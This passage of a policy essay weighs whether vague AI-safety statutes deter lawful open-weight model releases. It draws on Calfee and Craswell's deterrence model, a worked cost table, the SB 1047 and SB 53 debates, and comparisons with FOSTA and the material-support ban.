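Critics of vague laws predict that, without a safe harbour like the one in the rewritten statute, a developer with a borderline result will withhold its model even if a court would have allowed the release. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful conduct because they fear a court will find it unlawful. Judges worry about it most when the conduct is speech. Economic theory only partly supports the critics' prediction, because an unclear law can also make a company less careful.

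### Too much caution or too little

The standard analysis comes from Calfee and Craswell's working paper for the Federal Trade Commission's economics bureau, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), and the journal article that followed, Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). They considered a profit-maximising company that doesn't know how strict a court will be. The company may escape a penalty it deserves, which weakens its incentive to take care. But taking more care also lowers the chance of a penalty, so the company may take more care than the law requires.

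Suppose a developer who violates the standard pays a fixed fine, K. Let x be how risky a release is, B(x) the developer's benefit, L(x) the expected harm to other people, and F(x) the chance that the court's standard turns out to be stricter than x. The developer chooses x to maximise B(x) − K·F(x). The best level of risk for society, x*, is where a little more risk adds as much harm as benefit, so B′(x*) = L′(x*). At x*, the developer has a reason to be more cautious if K·F′(x*) is greater than L′(x*), and less cautious if it is smaller. F′ is the rate at which the chance of a fine rises with risk, so a high chance of a fine doesn't lead a developer to add safeguards unless the safeguards would reduce that chance.

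Suppose a release would earn a developer $200 million, and the developer can add moderate or heavy safeguards first. Heavy safeguards cost more, partly because they also block legitimate users. Lawmakers meant to require moderate safeguards, but they worded the law so loosely that the developer can only estimate what a court would decide. The fine is $200 million. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

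| Choice | Cost to the developer before any fine | Expected harm to others | Chance of a fine | Developer's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light safeguards | 0 | 100 | 90% | 180 |
| Moderate safeguards | 20 | 30 | 40% | 100 |
| Heavy safeguards | 60 | 20 | 10% | 80 |
| Withhold the model | 200 | 0 | 0% | 200 |

If the law were clear, the developer would choose moderate safeguards and pay only the $20 million they cost. Under the unclear law, heavy safeguards are its cheapest choice, so it spends an extra $40 million, which prevents $10 million of expected harm. But it still releases the model, and would withhold it only if the fine exceeded $1.4 billion.

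Weak enforcement reverses the result. If the state pursues only one violation in 20, the developer's total is $9 million with light safeguards, $24 million with moderate ones and $61 million with heavy ones, so the developer chooses light safeguards, which are too little. But a clear law enforced that rarely would also fail, because the expected fine for light safeguards would be $10 million, less than the cost of moderate ones.

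Vagueness can also make a developer careless when the state pursues every violation. Suppose the wording is so unclear that the chance of a fine is 50% with light safeguards, 45% with moderate ones and 40% with heavy ones, and that the expected total costs, including safeguards and fines, are $100 million, $110 million and $140 million. The developer chooses light safeguards because stronger ones reduce the chance of a fine too little to justify their cost.

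Calfee and Craswell found that risk-averse companies are more inclined to be too cautious, and that the size of the penalty for a slight violation matters a great deal. If a company just over the line pays only for the extra harm it caused by crossing it, it no longer has an incentive to be too cautious, although it may still take too few precautions. A legislature could therefore reduce excessive caution without defining "meaningful", by keeping fines low for releases only slightly over the line.

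Companies' complaints about vague laws are weak evidence that those laws change what companies do. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that greater uncertainty may change a company's compliance only slightly, while the higher chance of a regulator's disapproval still lowers its profits. They think this helps explain why large companies lobby for clearer rules and sometimes accept less favourable ones in exchange. A developer could sincerely object that "expert-level assistance" is vague and still release every model it planned to.

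### Open-weight developers and SB 1047

Developers of open-weight models have better grounds than companies that host their own models to object that unclear terms deter lawful releases. A company that runs a model on its own servers can release it to a few customers first, tighten the filters if a regulator complains, or withdraw it. An open-weight developer can't do any of this once people have downloaded the weights. It also can't stop anyone from retraining the model to remove its refusals, so adding safeguards may do little to reduce its legal risk.

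Its position resembles the example in which the chance of a fine falls only from 50% to 40%. That developer would release the model with light safeguards if the fine were below $400 million and withhold it if the fine were higher. Moderate and heavy safeguards would never be its cheapest choice. The developer in the table, whose safeguards do reduce its risk, would keep releasing until the fine reached $1.4 billion.

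Open-weight developers also receive less of the benefit from a release. Suppose a model is worth $200 million to the public, but the developer gives it away and earns only $40 million from related services. The developer would then withhold the model if the fine were above $80 million. The public would lose much more than the developer saved, and the people who lost the most would have no say in the decision.

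Opponents of California's SB 1047 made several of these arguments in 2024, before Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Mozilla (2024), writing with the AI organisations EleutherAI and Hugging Face, objected to the duty to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The bill said this did "not mean full certainty or practical certainty", an explanation Mozilla called open-ended. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, criticised a version that required developers to affirm that a model would "not come close to possessing a hazardous capability". The group objected that developers would have to certify this before they had begun testing. *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also said that unclear requirements endangered open source.

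Other opponents objected mainly to what the bill would do. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* predicted that it would gradually end open-source AI near the frontier and discourage research, including safety research that depends on access to models. Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, a newsletter post, argued that restricting open models would concentrate power in a few companies without keeping the models from bad actors. In letters published by the House Science Committee Democrats, opponents in Congress cited a July 2024 federal report that advised against restricting open weights at that time. They added that a developer could release a model in another state and Californians could still download it. These objections would apply equally to a ban with an exact numerical threshold.

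The bill's supporters replied that developers would only have to take reasonable steps based on good industry practice, not reduce risk to zero, and that many companies were already doing the testing. They also pointed out that the bill required no licence and did not let members of the public sue. Some argued that companies which considered the dangers imaginary should not mind being accountable for them. That argument doesn't answer the vagueness objection, because a company that is confident its model is safe may still doubt that a court will agree.

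Legislators answered some of the criticism by replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a term with a long history in the courts, and by limiting the shutdown duty to copies of a model that the developer controlled. A company that spent at least $10 million fine-tuning someone else's model would have become responsible for the result. But removing a model's refusals usually costs far less than that, so the original developer would have remained responsible for the modification it had most reason to fear. The bill's opponents were right that this would count against releasing a model's weights. Because the bill was vetoed, it is unknown how many developers would have withheld theirs.

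### Releases since SB 53 took effect

SB 53, which California enacted in its place, is a poor test of the theory because it doesn't prohibit dangerous releases. Its civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. In the example above, a fine of that size would add $900,000 to the expected cost of light safeguards, while moderate safeguards cost $20 million. A developer might still fear bad publicity or later lawsuits, but the fine alone would be very unlikely to change its decision.

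American companies have continued to release open-weight models since the law took effect in January 2026. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) noted that a major US laboratory had returned to open weights in the previous six weeks, and that Washington had debated a ban and declined to adopt one. Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM were among the companies that endorsed open-weight models in July (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*).

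Reflection, a new American developer backed by Nvidia, also entered the field. Olson (2026) reported in *A powerful new model from startup Reflection* on 4 October that the company was preparing an open-weight model. Reflection unveiled Beam, its first, the next day. Its chief executive argued that people can own intelligence only if it is open, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*. Reflection evidently saw a commercial reason to release the weights, and competition from Chinese models gave it another.

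These releases make it unlikely that SB 53 caused a general move away from open weights, but there might have been more of them without the law. As a startup, Reflection may also earn too little to face the law's penalties.

When companies have restricted or changed models, the known reasons had little to do with unclear legal terms. Amazon retrained its model because of its own test results, and Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the Commerce Department's order. But a company that withheld a model because of legal doubt might not announce it, since doing so could lead regulators to think the model was dangerous.

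OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex is the clearest example since SB 53 took effect of a company dealing with unclear wording, and OpenAI was arguably not cautious enough. It considered its own framework ambiguous about whether the model needed extra safeguards, and released the model without them. Calfee and Craswell's model would predict this when the penalty is small and the product is valuable. This is only one case, and OpenAI maintains that it complied with the law.

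### Platforms after FOSTA

Better evidence of deterrence comes from the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), a 2018 federal law with much heavier penalties. The act made it a crime to run an online platform "with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person", punishable by up to ten years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases. It also removed some of platforms' immunity from lawsuits over what their users post.

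Two days after Congress passed the act, the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its entire American personals section, including categories that had nothing to do with sex. In a statement quoted in MPR News' *Online crackdown of sex trafficking ads chills untargeted speech* (2018), Craigslist said that any service can be misused and that it could not take the risk "without jeopardizing all our other services". It also removed its therapeutic services section, where Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist, had advertised. Koszyk said he lost many clients as a result.

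*FOSTA in Legal Context* (Albert, Armbruster and colleagues, 2021) argues that companies' reactions to the law went far beyond its legal effects. Social media and video services changed their terms to exclude people in the sex trades, yet in more than two years prosecutors had brought only one case under the new criminal provision. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, also found only one such case by March 2021. Justice Department officials told GAO that the law was still new and that other criminal statutes had worked well. The small number of prosecutions therefore doesn't prove that platforms had nothing to fear, but they clearly withdrew services before courts had interpreted the law.

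Koszyk and four other plaintiffs challenged the act as vague and as a violation of free speech. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, observed in 2020 that "facilitate" could mean making prostitution easier in any way, which is close to uplift, or only aiding and abetting it. In *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States of America* (2023), Judge Patricia Millett, writing for the court, adopted the narrower meaning and held that aiding and abetting is settled enough to give fair notice. On that reading, the act does not cover general advocacy, safety advice for sex workers, or archives of old web pages.

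Some of the plaintiffs had therefore been avoiding lawful conduct. The Woodhull Freedom Foundation, for instance, had censored its own publications about sex work. A valid law can deter people for five years before a court clarifies that it doesn't cover their conduct, and some may still be deterred afterward. The digital rights group EFF welcomed the narrower reading but thought it still left online platforms uncertain.

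Vagueness is only part of the explanation, though. One small site's operator did object to the wording, complaining that "or facilitate" was "ill-defined", but Craigslist's statement is about liability for what users do, which would have worried it even under a clear law. The law's effect is also hard to isolate, because federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex advertisements, on 6 April 2018, five days before the act became law. GAO attributes the disruption of the market to both events.

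In *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, Zeng, Smith and Danaher studied the combined effect of the two closures. Both sites closed everywhere in the country within two weeks, so the researchers compared how outcomes changed in cities that had used them heavily and in cities that had used them little. They found no effect on reported trafficking cases, prostitution arrests, rapes or female homicides. Within a month, advertisements and visits at other sites, many of them abroad, had risen by nearly as much as the closed sites had lost.

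Albert and colleagues, by contrast, argue that losing these sites made sex work more dangerous, partly because workers could no longer screen clients or share warnings online. City crime figures may miss such harms. But neither study suggests that the withdrawals reduced trafficking, the law's purpose.

The Craigslist case most closely resembles decisions about open-weight models. Craigslist could close one section and keep the rest of its business, much as a company that earns money elsewhere can withhold a model's weights. A company whose main product is the model has far more to lose by withholding it. FOSTA also threatened prison, which SB 53 does not.

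### Aid groups and the material-support ban

In 2010, the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to the federal ban on material support for terrorist organisations. The ruling led many charities to worry about how far the law reached and whether it would discourage aid to places that badly needed it (Adelsberg, Pitts and Shebaya, 2013).

For *Pilot Empirical Survey Study on the Impact of Counterterrorism Measures*, Burniske and Modirzadeh (2017) surveyed aid workers online and received about 500 responses from nearly 50 countries and territories. Of those who answered the relevant question, 69% said that counterterrorism measures had chilled or curtailed their work, 19% reported no change and 9% said the measures had improved it. A smaller share, 38%, said the laws had caused their organisation to give up, change or stop activities. Many also found the laws unclear despite instructions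 from their organisations.

The 38% figure is more useful because it concerns what organisations did. Neither number is an estimate for aid workers in general, because the researchers sent the survey to organisations and professional networks they had identified, and people whose work had suffered may have been more likely to reply. The questions also covered counterterrorism laws from many countries, not only the American ban, and some of those laws may have been strict but clear.

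Aid to Somalia fell by 88% after the armed group al-Shabaab was put on a terrorist list in 2008, according to Common Dreams (2013), a news site reporting on a study for the United Nations and the Norwegian Refugee Council. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* concludes that fear of prosecution under American law slowed and reduced the famine response. But the same article says that donors' anti-terrorism laws also led directly to inadequate funding. Aid groups without money for a project would have to stop it even if the law were clear, so much of the 88% drop may have nothing to do with legal doubt.

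Together, the aid and FOSTA cases are strong evidence that broad laws with severe penalties can stop lawful activity, but they don't establish how much of that effect a clearer law would have avoided.

### The cost of having no ban

If a court struck down the example statute to avoid deterring lawful releases, the developer whose users succeeded 60% of the time would also be free to release its model. California's disclosure duties would still apply if that developer were large enough, and victims could sue after a disaster. Neither the duties nor the lawsuits would stop the release, and if the model had open weights, the developer could not recall it even if a later law required it to.

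Whether a vague ban is worth the lawful releases it deters depends heavily on the size of the danger. As a rough calculation, suppose a ban causes developers to withhold six lawful models, each worth $200 million to the public, and also stops one dangerous model. If that model could help someone cause a pandemic costing $10 trillion, the ban would be worth the $1.2 billion in lost benefits if it lowered the chance of that pandemic by more than 0.012 percentage points, or about 1 in 8,300.

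No uplift trial can measure so small a change in risk. Someone who believes that capable models add even slightly to the danger will find the vague ban worthwhile, while someone who believes that laboratory skill is still the main obstacle may not. The calculation also assumes that the ban keeps the dangerous model from attackers. Mozilla reported that on 1 September 2026 the four models ranked just behind the closed leaders on one widely used index were all open. Advertisers moved to foreign sites after FOSTA, and if attackers can similarly download a model nearly as good from abroad, the ban prevents less harm. But researchers can download that model too, so they also lose less when an American developer withholds its own.

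Courts can narrow a vague ban without striking it down, as in *Woodhull*. A successful as-applied challenge would protect a developer with a borderline result, but not the one at 60%. Either approach takes years, during which cautious developers may withhold lawful models. A legislature can act sooner, for example by adding a safe harbour.

### Evidence that would separate the two kinds of deterrence

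To find out whether vagueness deters releases, researchers would need to study a law that becomes clearer without becoming stricter or more lenient. They might get the chance if New York's financial services department defines the terms in the RAISE Act. They could then compare models before and after the definition, according to how close their trial results are to the legal threshold. Comparing New York with California would be of little use, because developers release the same model in every state.

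If vague terms were deterring releases, a clearer definition should lead developers to release models that turn out to be just below the legal threshold, and should make little difference to models far above it. It should change much less if developers were withholding models because they objected to what the law requires or thought the models were dangerous.

A study of whether unclear terms deter lawful releases would need records of the models that companies did not release, including trial results, the date of each decision and the reasons staff gave at the time. Public documents mostly describe released models. A regulator or an independent verifier could collect the records of unreleased models in confidence, although companies would probably write their reasons more carefully if they knew someone would read them.

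An experiment could be quicker. Researchers could show lawyers and executives at AI companies the same invented trial results, randomly assign each person one of two laws, and ask which models they would withhold. One law would ban "meaningful uplift", and the other would set a numerical limit at the median of what a separate group of lawyers thought the phrase meant. Both laws would then be about equally strict, so any difference in the share of lawful models withheld would be due mainly to vagueness. Varying the fine would also test Calfee and Craswell's model. Participants would not be risking real money, so their answers might exaggerate or understate what their companies would do.

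Researchers could also check whether platforms reopened lawful services after the 2023 FOSTA ruling, which made the law clearer without changing its text or penalties. Platforms that had closed such services because of the word "facilitate" then had less reason to keep them closed. If few services reopened, that would suggest platforms mainly feared liability itself, although some may have found by then that restoring an old service was not worth the expense.
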